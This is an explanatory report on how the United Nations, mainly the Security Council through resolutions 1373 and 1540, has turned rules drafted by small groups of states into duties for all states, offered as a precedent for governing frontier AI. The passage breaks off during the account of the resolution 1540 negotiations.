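# Making small-group rules universal through the United Nations, and whether it could work for frontier AI

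## Small-group rules and the ways the United Nations can adopt them

Universalization is any step that makes a small group's rule apply, in law or in practice, to states outside the group. The small group is a club, meaning a set of states that restricts its membership and writes rules for its members. A universal body, by contrast, is open to practically every state. The standard example is the United Nations, which has 193 member states.

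The UN Security Council has required every state to act against terrorist financing (resolution 1373 of 2001) and to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups (resolution 1540 of 2004). It has also urged all states to follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a club that writes rules against money laundering, and supported the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds that fund wars out of trade. These are the nearest precedents for extending rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from the few states whose companies build it to all the others.

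### Why states write rules in clubs and then want everyone bound

Small groups can agree on rules quickly. The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989, and its members had forty recommendations against laundering drug money ready in 1990. According to FATF's own history of the recommendations, they were revised in 1996 to reach well beyond drug money. By contrast, states from around the world took nine years to agree on the text of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which entered into force twelve years later.

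Clubs also hold expertise that a general political body lacks. After 2001 the Security Council had ordered states to stop terrorist financing and control their borders, and it had said little about how a bank supervisor or a customs office should go about it. Millar, Ipe and colleagues (2006), in *Report on Standards and Best Practices for Improving States' Implementation*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, looked for the missing detail in the work of technical organisations. The head of the Council's own counter-terrorism staff, Javier Rupérez, told them that bodies such as FATF had already "invented the wheel". (Some of the others he had in mind, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, have nearly every state as a member and so are not clubs at all.)

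States that have the same problem, and roughly the same stake in solving it, can agree on a demanding rule that a wider group would weaken. A small group whose members account for most of the relevant activity can also do a lot alone. The Kimberley Process brought in the major countries that mine, trade and cut diamonds, so its rules covered most of the world's stones from the start.

Because the club doesn't include every country, people can still get around its rules. A launderer who meets strict questions at a bank in one country can open an account in another. A smuggler can carry diamonds over a border and export them from a state that issues no certificates. The stricter the club's rule, the more an outsider can earn by not adopting it. Firms in member countries pay for checks that their foreign competitors skip, so they press their governments for the same rules for both.

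The other reason is legitimacy, which is harder to secure. States object, with some justice, when a club starts to judge or penalise them under rules they had no vote on. Millar and colleagues thought that the Council's staff could not go on using outside standards informally for this reason, and wanted formal endorsement to give the standards "universality, transparency, and objectivity". The G8 leaders had made a similar request in July 2006, encouraging the Council to endorse the counter-terrorism recommendations of FATF and several other bodies "on an expedited basis". But a Council vote supplies only part of the missing legitimacy, because 178 of the 193 member states have no seat on the Council at any given time.

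### What the Assembly and the Council can do

Every member state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, allow the Assembly to discuss almost anything and make recommendations. It can make binding decisions about the organisation's own affairs, such as the budget, but it can only recommend how states should behave. A recommendation on peace and security needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and states are not legally bound to follow even a unanimous one.

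The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on anything other than procedure takes nine votes, which under Article 27 must include the "concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five can therefore veto such a decision by voting against it. The Council has long let resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971).

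Four articles of the Charter together allow this small body to bind everyone:

- Article 39: the Council determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists.
- Article 41: it may then decide on measures short of armed force, and call upon members to apply them.
- Article 25: all members have agreed in advance to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council".
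- Article 103: where a member's duties under the Charter conflict with its duties under another treaty, the Charter duties prevail.

Articles 39 and 41 are in Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace, and a resolution that invokes them usually ends its preamble with the words "Acting under Chapter VII". Article 2 normally bars the United Nations from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, with an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That exception matters to any club whose rules concern domestic criminal law or the supervision of private companies. The examples in Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport and diplomatic relations, look like sanctions on one misbehaving country. It is disputed whether the Council may also impose general, open-ended duties on all states, a practice that lawyers call Council legislation.

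Article 25 of the UN Charter makes the Security Council's decisions binding on members. The Council also constantly makes recommendations, often in the same resolution as a decision, and these are not binding under Article 25. Treating every resolution as binding is a common mistake. Even *United Nations Security Council resolutions and export controls*, a guide from the World Trade Organization's secretariat, states flatly that Council resolutions bind all members.

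### The routes from a club to everyone

A small group that wants its rule to apply everywhere can take several routes, which differ in how legally binding the result is.

A binding Security Council decision is the strongest way to make a small group's rule universal. The Council writes the rule into a resolution, and every member state is bound from the day it is adopted, without having to sign or ratify anything. This is also the fastest way. The Council adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A decision needs nine votes and no veto, so any one permanent member can block a rule it opposes.

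An endorsement is a resolution that praises or recommends a standard without making it legally binding. Both the Security Council and the General Assembly can endorse standards. The Council's resolution on the Kimberley Process is an endorsement. Global Witness, an advocacy group that had campaigned against conflict diamonds, welcomed it as a resolution under Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on peaceful settlement, where the Council mostly makes recommendations. According to a 2003 United Nations background note, the Assembly had also urged all states to support the efforts of the producing and trading countries.

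An endorsement can carry weight in practice. In March 2019 the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 2462 (2019)*, on terrorist financing. The Council's counter-terrorism committee explained in the United Nations' *Security Council adopts landmark resolution on countering terrorism financing* that the text built on earlier resolutions, a 1999 treaty and FATF's recommendations. FATF (2019) announced the same day that the Council had recognised its "essential role" and was urging all countries to implement its standards. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Calling upon Member States to Combat, Criminalize* (2019) reports that in the debate the ambassador of Poland, which has no seat of its own in FATF, described Council resolutions and FATF standards as one "tangible universal framework". This was probably about right as a description of how governments behave,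 but it was legally wrong, because the resolutions contain binding duties but do not make the FATF standards binding.

Incorporation by reference means making an outside standard binding by naming it in a binding text. The Security Council did this in resolution 1718 of October 2006, when it barred all states from supplying North Korea with goods on certain nuclear and missile lists. The lists came from two export-control clubs, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, and even states that belonged to neither had to apply them in their dealings with North Korea. By contrast, resolution 1540 requires every state to have export controls on weapons-related goods, but as the WTO secretariat points out, neither the resolution nor the committee that oversees it requires any particular control list.

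A UN text that names a standard makes it binding only if the words requiring states to follow it are themselves binding. If the text refers to the standard as it stood on a given day, the UN must act again to adopt each revision the small group makes. But if it refers to the standard as amended from time to time, the group can change the law for everyone without another UN vote. The Council took the first, more cautious option with the North Korean lists. In a field that changes quickly, that option would require frequent votes, while the alternative would give a few states lasting power over all the others.

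Converting a club's rule into a treaty is slower, and the treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The rule becomes the starting point for a negotiation open to all states. For example, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, opened a convention against bribing foreign officials in 1997. The same offence was included in the 2003 UN Convention against Corruption, which now has about 190 parties. This process usually leads to dilution, the weakening of a standard as more states have to agree to it. The OECD sends reviewers to every party to its convention and publishes their full reports, while the UN convention requires the reviewed state's consent both for a country visit and for publication of the full report.

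### Food standards and the specialised-body route

A specialised body, meaning a technical organisation with near-universal membership, can also adopt a standard by its own procedure. Some other agreement may later give the standard legal force.

The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards, shows how much that later step can matter. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, created the Codex commission in the early 1960s. Its members, now almost every state, agree on limits such as the maximum safe residue of a veterinary drug in meat. For three decades, governments could ignore any standard they disliked.

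The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect in January 1995. Article 3 requires members to base their food-safety measures on international standards where these exist, and an annex names the Codex standards as the relevant ones. A measure that conforms to Codex is presumed lawful. Governments may adopt stricter measures if they can justify them scientifically.

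Votes in the Codex commission now had different consequences, although the standards themselves had not been rewritten. In July 1995 its members adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. This was a thin majority for a body that prefers consensus, and the European Community, which banned such beef, was on the losing side. The United States and Canada then challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the Europeans had not supported the ban with a proper risk assessment. It also rejected the argument that a measure "based on" a standard must conform to it, because that reading would have made Codex recommendations binding.

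So the reference gave the food standards legal weight, though less than full incorporation would have. It also made the technical body more political, because delegates who think they are writing advice will accept a text that they would fight if they expected a trade tribunal to use it.

### What the verbs ask of a state

Whether a numbered paragraph in a Council resolution imposes a duty or makes a suggestion depends mostly on its opening verb. Diplomats negotiate these operative verbs at length, and the verbs can be roughly ranked by strength.

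The strongest verb the UN Security Council can use in a resolution is "decides". In paragraphs 1 and 2 of *Resolution 1373 on Threats to International Peace and Security* (2001), the Council "decides that all States shall", among other things, freeze terrorists' funds without delay and make it a crime to collect money for terrorist acts. A state that does not comply breaches the Charter.

Paragraph 3 instead "calls upon" states to exchange information faster and to join the existing anti-terrorism treaties "as soon as possible". On the usual reading, this is an exhortation that a state ought to consider in good faith but can decide against without committing a breach. The Council could have ordered states to carry out every provision of the treaties, but it ordered only some of them and left each government to decide whether to join.

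"Urges" and "strongly urges" are recommendations, and "strongly" adds political pressure but no legal duty. "Welcomes" and "supports" are the weakest terms because they express approval without requesting action. In its Kimberley resolution, whose text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Strong Support for 'Kimberley Process'* (2003), the Council "strongly supports" the certification scheme and "welcomes" the diamond industry's voluntary self-regulation. It addresses states directly only in the last paragraph, where it "urges" them to take part.

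Several of these verbs can occur in one resolution. Resolution 1617 of July 2005, reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Sanctions Against Al-Qaida, Taliban* (2005), is a good one to practise on, because the Council adopted all of it under Chapter VII:

- In paragraph 1 it "decides that all States shall" freeze the assets of people and groups on its Al-Qaida and Taliban list.
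- In paragraph 7 it "strongly urges" all member states to implement FATF's forty recommendations on money laundering and nine on terrorist financing.
- In paragraph 10 it "calls on" them to report on what they have done about newly listed names, using a checklist, by 1 March 2006.

Suppose a country leaves a listed man's bank account open and also has no law requiring its banks to check who their customers are, as FATF asks. The open account puts the country in breach of paragraph 1. The missing law goes against paragraph 7, but that paragraph is not binding, so the country has broken no duty under the resolution. Adopting a resolution under Chapter VII does not make every paragraph binding. For the same reason, resolution 1617 did not incorporate FATF's standards by reference, although it named them and was partly binding.

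The verb is strong evidence of whether a paragraph binds states, but it isn't conclusive, especially in the middle of the ladder. In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice held that a paragraph of a 1970 resolution was binding even though the Council used the words "calls upon". The paragraph called on all states to avoid certain dealings with South Africa, which was then occupying Namibia unlawfully. The Court also rejected the idea that only measures under Chapter VII can bind. To decide whether the Council had used its power under Article 25, it looked at the terms of the resolution, the discussions leading to it, the Charter provisions invoked and the other circumstances.

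States still argue about whether a Council resolution is binding when the stakes are high. On 25 March 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2728, which "demands" an immediate ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan. The United States abstained, and its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, called the resolution "nonbinding". The Sunday Post reported that a British minister, Lord Ahmad, told Parliament that his government considered it binding. *Why Today's UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire Is Legally Binding* (2024), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog on the day of the vote, argues for the British view. *Gaza war*, a University of Liverpool explainer, reaches the same conclusion, based on the Court's advice to study a resolution's wording closely before deciding whether it binds. The Court's test seems to favour this view, because "demands" is hard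 to read as a mere wish. But the Council has no standing court to rule on such disputes, so a government that prefers the weaker reading can act on it for a long time.

In practice, a request from the Council can also come to be treated as a requirement. Resolution 1540 "calls upon" states to submit a first report on what they have done. The WTO secretariat's guide, which a UN department reviewed, describes this as something all members "are required" to do.

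### Who drafted the rule, who adopted it and who enforces it

A rule has a drafter, who decides what is in it, and an adopter, whose approval gives it whatever standing it has with outsiders. Someone also has to check whether states comply and put pressure on those that don't. In the four main cases, these roles do not all fall to the same body. People often blur them by saying that the United Nations "made" FATF's rules law, or that it "enforces" resolution 1373.

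| Case | Who drafted it | Who adopted it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (terrorist financing and support) | The United States, borrowing in part from a 1999 UN treaty | Security Council, with binding duties | Each state through its own law; a Council committee monitors |
| Resolution 1540 (weapons and private groups) | The United States with the other permanent members, then the rest of the Council | Security Council, with binding duties | Each state through its own law; a Council committee collects reports |
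| FATF recommendations | FATF's members | FATF's members; the Council urges all states to apply them | FATF and its regional partner bodies, through reviews and public lists; banks, through their choice of customers |
| Kimberley Process | More than 30 governments, the European Community, the diamond industry and civil society groups | The participants, at Interlaken in 2002; Council and Assembly endorsed it | Participants' own customs and export authorities, which refuse uncertified stones |

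The small group that shaped the two resolutions was part of the Council that adopted them. FATF and the Kimberley participants, by contrast, finished their texts outside the Council. The Council met for only two minutes to adopt its Kimberley resolution and two minutes to adopt resolution 1617, so any real bargaining had happened before those meetings.

The same government can also take part at every stage. When the Security Council voted on terrorist financing in 2019, FATF's president, Marshall Billingslea, briefed it. He was then also an assistant secretary in the US Treasury, and the United States is a permanent member of the Council. Such overlap makes adoption much easier, but it also gives outsiders a reason to doubt that a Council vote is an independent check on the group that wrote the rules.

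The United Nations contributes least to enforcement. Under Article 48 of the Charter, members carry out the Council's decisions themselves, directly and through the international agencies they belong to. The Council has no inspectors in banks or at border posts. In the 2019 debate, India's representative complained that, going by public information, states' reports on implementing sanctions had not been updated for more than a decade, and that no effective action had followed known cases of non-compliance. The committee for resolution 1540 keeps a table of each state's laws and controls, but the WTO secretariat notes that these tables are not meant to measure compliance. The Council has never made FATF's recommendations binding as a whole, yet a finance ministry may well worry more about a bad FATF review than about a late report to the United Nations.

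## Binding duties on every state through resolution 1373

Security Council resolution 1373 obliges every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny terrorists safe haven. The Council adopted it on 28 September 2001, in response to al-Qaida's attacks on the United States, and gave it no end date. Lawyers usually treat it as the first example of Council legislation, a disputed practice.

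### Two days from draft to vote

The United States proposed the resolution on Wednesday 26 September, PBS (2001) reported. The Council discussed it behind closed doors and met to vote on Friday evening. According to the UN Security Council's record of its *4385th meeting* (2001), the president, Jean-David Levitte of France, opened the meeting at 9.55 p.m. and closed it at 10 p.m. All fifteen members voted in favour by show of hands, and none made a statement.

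The Security Council settled the text in only two days, although it reached far into domestic law. *UN Security Council Enacts New Measures Against Terrorism* (Aita, 2001) quoted the US ambassador, John Negroponte, who called it "an unprecedented resolution against terrorism". The United Nations had 189 members at the time, so 174 governments took on duties under a text they could not vote on. *Counterterrorism and the United Nations Security Council Since 9/11* (Rosand, Millar and Fink, 2022), a review that drew on meetings with more than 500 people, found that Council members continued this practice, drafting later resolutions on terrorism with "little or no input from other states".

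### What the resolution orders

The preamble of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* describes the 11 September attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", as a threat to international peace and security. *The Sources of International Norms and Standards*, a chapter in the International Monetary Fund's handbook on laws against terrorist financing, says the Council had previously made this finding only about particular acts. The broader finding allowed the Council to order measures unconnected to al-Qaida.

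The numbered paragraphs name no group, country or person, which was also new. Resolutions 1267 of 1999 and 1333 of 2000 had ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban and of Osama bin Laden and his associates, and a Council committee chose the names. Under resolution 1373, each government decides whose assets to freeze.

Paragraph 1 requires states to prevent terrorist financing, make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts, and freeze the assets of people who commit or assist such acts. States must also forbid anyone on their territory to make funds or financial services available to those people. The IMF distinguishes financing a terrorist act, which paragraph 1(b) requires states to criminalize, from financing a terrorist, which paragraph 1(d) requires them to prohibit. For example, a man who sends a terrorist cousin money to buy explosives is financing a terrorist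 act, while one who pays only the cousin's rent is financing a terrorist.

Paragraph 2 covers almost everything else. States must:

- refrain from supporting terrorists, actively or passively, and suppress recruitment and the supply of weapons;
- warn other states of planned attacks;
- deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts;
- bring those people to justice, with terrorist acts as serious offences in domestic law;
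- help one another's criminal investigations;
- control their borders, and prevent the forgery of identity papers and travel documents.

Most countries would need new legislation to do all this. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Parliamentary Handbook on Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2024) describes the duties as binding and requiring states to legislate.

The non-binding paragraph 3 asks states to share information and join treaties. It also asks them to check that asylum seekers have not taken part in terrorism, and to reject political motives as grounds for refusing to extradite alleged terrorists. The clause on asylum seekers contains the resolution's only mention of human rights standards, so the binding paragraphs have no such safeguard.

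In paragraph 6 the Council set up a committee to monitor the resolution and called upon states to report to it within 90 days, by 27 December 2001. Most governments and commentators treated this request as a duty, as they did the later one in resolution 1540. The IMF similarly advised lawmakers that although paragraph 3 was a recommendation, the difference between a recommendation and a duty might not matter much in practice, because the committee was to monitor the whole resolution and the Council had said it was determined to see the resolution fully implemented.

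### What the Council took from the 1999 convention

Much of resolution 1373's wording on terrorist financing came from the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, which the General Assembly had adopted on 9 December 1999. The treaty began with the G8, whose foreign ministers named terrorist fundraising as a priority in May 1998. That autumn France proposed a draft to the United Nations, and a committee open to every member state negotiated the text. The process took a little over a year from France's proposal to adoption.

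The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, but only Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had ratified it by 11 September 2001. Resolution 1373 made part of its content binding on all other states, whether or not they ratified it.

| Duty in resolution 1373 | Nearest provision in the 1999 convention | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1(b): punish the funding of terrorist acts | Articles 2 and 4 | Very similar wording, but the resolution omits the definition of a terrorist act |
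| 1(c): freeze terrorists' assets | Article 8 | The resolution covers all of a terrorist's assets; the convention covers funds linked to an offence, and also requires steps to detect and confiscate them |
| 1(d): ban funds and financial services for terrorists | None | New |
| 2(c): deny safe haven | None | New as a general duty |
| 2(f): assist other states' investigations | Article 12 | Both require "the greatest measure of assistance" |
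| 2(g): control borders and travel documents | Article 18, on cash carried across borders | Mostly new |

The Council left out Article 18 of the convention, which requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and asks states to consider more detailed rules borrowed from FATF. FATF issued its own special recommendations on terrorist financing a month after the resolution. The Council also dropped the convention's exemption for purely domestic cases, in which the suspect is a national of the state where the offence took place and is still there.

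Resolution 1373 also left out several of the convention's protections for individuals and states. Article 15 of the convention lets a state refuse extradition if it has substantial grounds for believing that the other government wants to punish someone for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinion. Article 17 guarantees fair treatment to anyone in custody. Governments can take disputes about the convention to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, and they can withdraw from it with a year's notice. A state can't withdraw from resolution 1373 without leaving the United Nations.

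Resolution 1373 was only partly a club's rule. Its central offence came from the 1999 convention, whose text every UN member had been free to negotiate. That is a much more legitimate origin than that of a standard written by thirty governments for themselves. But governments that accepted the text in 1999 had not yet agreed to be bound by it. They could expect their parliaments to decide later whether to join, and in most countries the Council acted first. The Council also kept the convention's main duties without the limits that states had negotiated alongside them, and added duties that the wider membership had never discussed. The resolution was club-made to the extent that fifteen governments, working from an American draft, chose what to keep, drop and add.

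The convention itself then spread quickly. By the end of 2001, when signing closed, 132 states had signed it, and by April 2003 it was in force for 80. The Council's call for states to join was not binding but seems to have worked, though the attacks would probably have persuaded many governments anyway. There is no good way to separate the two effects.

### The missing definition of terrorism

Resolution 1373 requires states to punish terrorist acts but doesn't define them. UN members had argued about a definition for decades, mainly over whether it should cover armed resistance to foreign occupation and the actions of a state's own forces. The Council would almost certainly not have settled these questions in two days. According to *UNSC 1373 and the War against Terror* (Schenker 2001), the committee's first chairman, the British ambassador Sir Jeremy Greenstock, thought that defining terrorism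 was not the committee's business and that its task was to "establish the highest common denominator of action against terrorism" in every country.

The convention did offer a usable definition. Its first part covers offences under nine older treaties, such as hijacking aircraft, taking hostages and bombing public places. The second part covers any other act intended to cause death or serious injury to civilians, or to others taking no active part in an armed conflict, if its purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to do something. The Council could have made this definition binding by naming it in paragraph 1. The IMF read the opening of that paragraph as an apparent reference to the convention, and advised lawmakers that implementing the convention would satisfy the duty to criminalise funding. That was sensible advice, but governments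 could still write a wider definition.

Many states defined terrorism broadly. Ethiopia's Anti-Terrorism Proclamation of 2009 covered serious damage to property and serious disruption of any public service, if the person wanted to advance a political, religious or ideological cause by coercing the government. A political strike that stopped the buses could therefore count as terrorism. The penalties ran from fifteen years in prison to death. In 2012 a court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to eighteen years under the law, which Ethiopia replaced in 2020.

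Saudi Arabia's terrorism law, in force from February 2014, defined terrorism to include acts intended to disturb public order or harm the reputation of the state. The interior ministry's regulations, issued the following month, added the promotion of atheism. That July a court sentenced Waleed Abu al-Khair, a human rights lawyer, to fifteen years in prison. A new law in 2017 removed the reference to reputation but kept the one to public order.

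Both governments had imprisoned critics before they had these laws, so the repression shouldn't be blamed on the United Nations. But the Council had told them to legislate against terrorism without giving other governments an agreed definition by which to judge the resulting laws. Rosand and colleagues concluded that states had used the Council's framework against political opponents, and that this had helped make such misuse look legitimate. Elizabeth Joyce, an official on the Council's counter-terrorism staff, also listed overly broad definitions and their misuse among the "important shortcomings" in *Presentation on the Global Implementation Survey 2021* (Joyce, 2021).

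The gap also causes trouble for governments that want the resolution to work. In November 2002 the committee took the position that states must freeze the assets of suspects identified by other states, as well as those on the Council's lists. The IMF noted that governments had doubts about this, because definitions varied and the requesting state was often reluctant to share its evidence. A government that receives such a request may be unable to tell whether the suspect is a bomber or an exiled journalist.

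The Council came closest to filling the gap in resolution 1566 of October 2004. A month earlier, gunmen had seized a school in Beslan, in southern Russia, and more than 330 people had died. Rosand and colleagues write that Russian pressure after the attack brought the Council near to agreeing on a definition. Paragraph 3 of the resolution describes criminal acts that meet three conditions together:

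- the person intends to cause death or serious bodily injury, or takes hostages;
- the purpose is to provoke terror, intimidate a population or compel a government or international organisation;
- the act is already an offence under the international treaties on terrorism.

Neither the Ethiopian bus strike nor Saudi atheism would meet this description, which UN human rights experts have used as a benchmark ever since. But its legal effect is modest. The Council "recalls" that such acts are never justifiable and "calls upon" states to prevent and punish them. It did not present the description as a definition or order states to amend laws that go further.

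### The committee, its staff and the reports

The Counter-Terrorism Committee has the same fifteen member states as the Council. Greenstock described it in 2001 as a body for monitoring and analysis, with no role in law enforcement. That October, the committee asked every government what laws it had or was planning, what executive action it had taken, and how it was working with other states.

By the end of 2003 all 191 UN members had sent at least a first report, a remarkable response by UN standards. Sympathy for the United States and fear both played a part. Schenker wrote that an Iranian member of parliament, Elaheh Kula'i, warned her colleagues in October 2001 that reluctance to implement UN resolutions on terrorism could have "consequences" for the country.

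The committee answered each report with questions and a new deadline, and governments began to miss the deadlines. The committee on al-Qaida and the Taliban also asked for reports, as did the resolution 1540 committee from 2004. In a small foreign ministry, the same official might have to answer all three. Diplomats came to call the problem reporting fatigue, but some states also lacked the means to carry out the measures they were supposed to report on.

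In March 2004, through resolution 1535, the Council gave the committee a professional staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED). Its experts took over much of the assessment work. They draw up a survey of each state from official and public sources and then discuss it with the government. They also visit states, but each visit needs the host government's approval. By September 2024, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments*, CTED had made 205 visits to 119 states, and 74 of the 193 UN members had never had a visit.

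Outsiders see little of the results. The national reports are public only for 2001 to 2006, and CTED shares its survey of each state with that state alone. Few governments publish the reports on visits, although Finland has done so. *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (Global Observatory, 2025), by Naureen Chowdhury Fink, a former CTED official and one of Rosand's co-authors, says that CTED sometimes finishes a report long after the visit, or not at all. This makes the reports less useful to the agencies that are supposed to help states fix the problems. CTED does publish findings by region, but Joyce said of its global survey that it "sometimes names and praises, but never names and shames". Confidentiality probably makes governments more willing to let the experts in, but it also spares them embarrassment when they ignore the advice.

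### What states have done with their duties

The most recent worldwide assessment is CTED's *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021). The Council discontinued the surveys that year. CTED found that almost all states had made terrorist financing a crime and that most had criminalised terrorist acts in line with the treaties. By January 2021, 168 states had ratified more than ten of the nineteen international instruments on terrorism. On the resolution's twentieth anniversary, the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee (2021) counted the new laws and ratifications among its main successes.

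Many more states have passed the laws than have used them. A large majority had never used their own powers to designate a terrorist and freeze the person's assets. Some could do so only through criminal proceedings or administrative steps, which are too slow to meet the duty to freeze "without delay". Officials in many countries still confused the freezing duty in resolution 1373 with the one that applies to names on the Council's lists.

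An unused power isn't always a failure. CTED reported that no Pacific island state had ever suffered a terrorist attack, so a government there may have nobody to designate. The shortage of convictions for terrorist financing is harder to excuse, since CTED found few even where the risk was high. This is partly because prosecutors often struggle to use financial intelligence as evidence and charge suspects with other offences instead. The survey gives no worldwide count of convictions or freezes, so the size of the gap is unclear.

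It is harder still to say whether the resolution has reduced terrorism. Rosand and colleagues credit the Council with encouraging measures that made it harder for terrorists to travel and raise funds. They also point out that it kept adding requirements without ever reviewing how these affected the threat or the communities subject to them. CTED itself judged that most states had not done enough on human rights, and critics have documented harm to charities in particular.

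The political agreement behind these measures has weakened. The General Assembly has its own non-binding counter-terrorism strategy, which states had always renewed by consensus. On 1 July 2026 it went to a vote for the first time and passed by 141 to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. According to Saul's *A House Divided* (2026), the United States had circulated a shorter draft that cut references to human rights and privacy but kept, and in places expanded, the provisions on terrorist financing and border management.

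Resolution 1373 stays in force until the Council decides otherwise, and any permanent member could veto a decision to end it. CTED's mandate, by contrast, expires. Security Council Report (2025) found that in December 2025 fourteen of the fifteen Council members wanted to extend it by the usual four years but settled for about three. If the Council lets the mandate lapse on 5 January 2029, states will keep every duty in the resolution, but the committee will lose the experts who check whether states comply.

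## Keeping weapons from private actors through resolution 1540

Security Council resolution 1540 obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. The Council adopted it on 28 April 2004 and reused most of the method of resolution 1373: general duties under Chapter VII, no end date and a committee to receive reports. But the drafting took seven months, compared with two days for resolution 1373, and the Council had no recent treaty from which to copy the main duties. A few governments wrote more of the text themselves, though other states had a better chance to object to it.

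### From a speech to a draft

Three treaties already dealt with these weapons: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. They mainly restrict governments, although the chemical convention also requires its parties to criminalize the same acts by individuals. A treaty does not bind states that haven't joined it, and India, Israel and Pakistan had never joined the nuclear one. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, thought amending the nuclear and biological treaties would have required long and politically difficult negotiations.

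On 23 September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution that would make all members criminalise the spread of these weapons, control exports strictly and secure sensitive materials. The idea came partly from Britain. Earlier that year Britain had suggested to its European partners a "Counter-Proliferation Committee" that would draw on experience with the resolution 1373 committee, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005).

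The case for action soon became much easier to make. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had been running a private network that sold nuclear technology to other governments. Western governments intercepted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and a week later Bush urged the Council to pass his proposal quickly. Until then officials had mostly worried about terrorists as buyers, but the affair showed that private actors could also be sellers, with states as their customers.

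The United States and Britain worked on the text first and then brought in the other three permanent members. A draft circulated among the five in October 2003, and Russia produced its own informal version. The elected members formally joined the talks only in March 2004. But the talks leaked, and Datan thinks the negotiators allowed this because they knew they would need wider support. Campaign groups got hold of the drafts, sent the Council's members alternative wording and pressed for a public debate.

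### How the text changed

Because so many drafts got out, it is possible to see what the sponsors gave away and what they added.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Text of 28 April 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect cargo | December 2003: states should "cooperate to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" | Paragraph 10: states should "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" |
| Chapter VII | No mention on 16 December; attached to two paragraphs by 19 December | Covers every numbered paragraph |
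| Monitoring | Before March 2004: reports to the Council's president or the Secretary-General, no committee | A committee of all Council members, for up to two years |
| Disarmament | No mention | Two references, both in the preamble |
| Missiles and other means of delivery | Systems "intended" to carry the weapons | Systems "specially designed" to carry them |

The largest concession was on stopping ships. In December 2002 Spanish forces had boarded the *So San*, which was carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, and the United States let the ship go because it had no legal authority to seize the cargo. According to Ahlström, the United States wanted the Council to grant that authority in a binding resolution. The December 2003 draft only called upon states to interdict shipments, and only as far as existing law allowed. Even so, other governments had good reason to worry about loose wording,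 because the United States and Britain had invaded Iraq that March on their own disputed reading of earlier resolutions.

China objected to the word "interdict", and the draft of 24 March no longer contained it. In the public debate, the Chinese ambassador, Wang Guangya, told the Council that the sponsors had deleted the reference at his delegation's request (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004). Datan writes that China was the last of the five permanent members to accept the draft, and did so only after this change. The United States continued to organise interdictions through the Proliferation Security Initiative, a club it had launched in May 2003.

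The monitoring arrangements became stronger as the talks went on. The United States at first resisted any follow-up body and accepted the committee in its final form only two weeks before the vote. The April draft set up the committee for six months. Pakistan thought the committee unnecessary, Algeria wanted a fixed end, Russia suggested at least a year, and the European Union asked for two years. The sponsors settled on two years, which gave the Europeans a workable committee and let the doubters think of it as temporary.

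The references to disarmament were meant to satisfy the many states that have no such weapons and resented a text that dealt only with who else might get them. One reference was added before the public debate and the other after it. Datan suspects that the sponsors had expected the demand and held the references back so they would have something to concede. If so, they conceded little, because the references are in the preamble, which creates no duties.

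### The open debate of 22 April

Six states outside the Council, including Canada, Mexico and South Africa, had asked for a public meeting on the draft. The Council rarely allows this before a vote. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the president limited each to four minutes. The Philippine representative, who spoke first, said that "those who are bound should be heard." He pointed out that his country made no such weapons and had nothing to spread, yet would have the same duties as countries that did.

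Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, raised the most objections. He doubted that the Council could prescribe legislation, a question that other states raised too. He also complained that a text about private actors put all its duties on states, that Chapter VII might later be used to justify force, that the Council reserved the right to take further decisions, and that the definitions were unclear. He added that the sponsors had publicly given assurances on some of these points during the informal talks but were reluctant to put them in the text.

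Malaysia spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. According to the UN Security Council's record of the afternoon meeting, the movement supported the draft's aim but wanted clearer definitions, no use of Chapter VII, and disarmament included in the numbered paragraphs. It also wanted an eventual treaty on the subject. Brazil and Algeria argued that Article 25 of the Charter already made the Council's decisions binding, so the sponsors could drop Chapter VII or limit it to the first three paragraphs.

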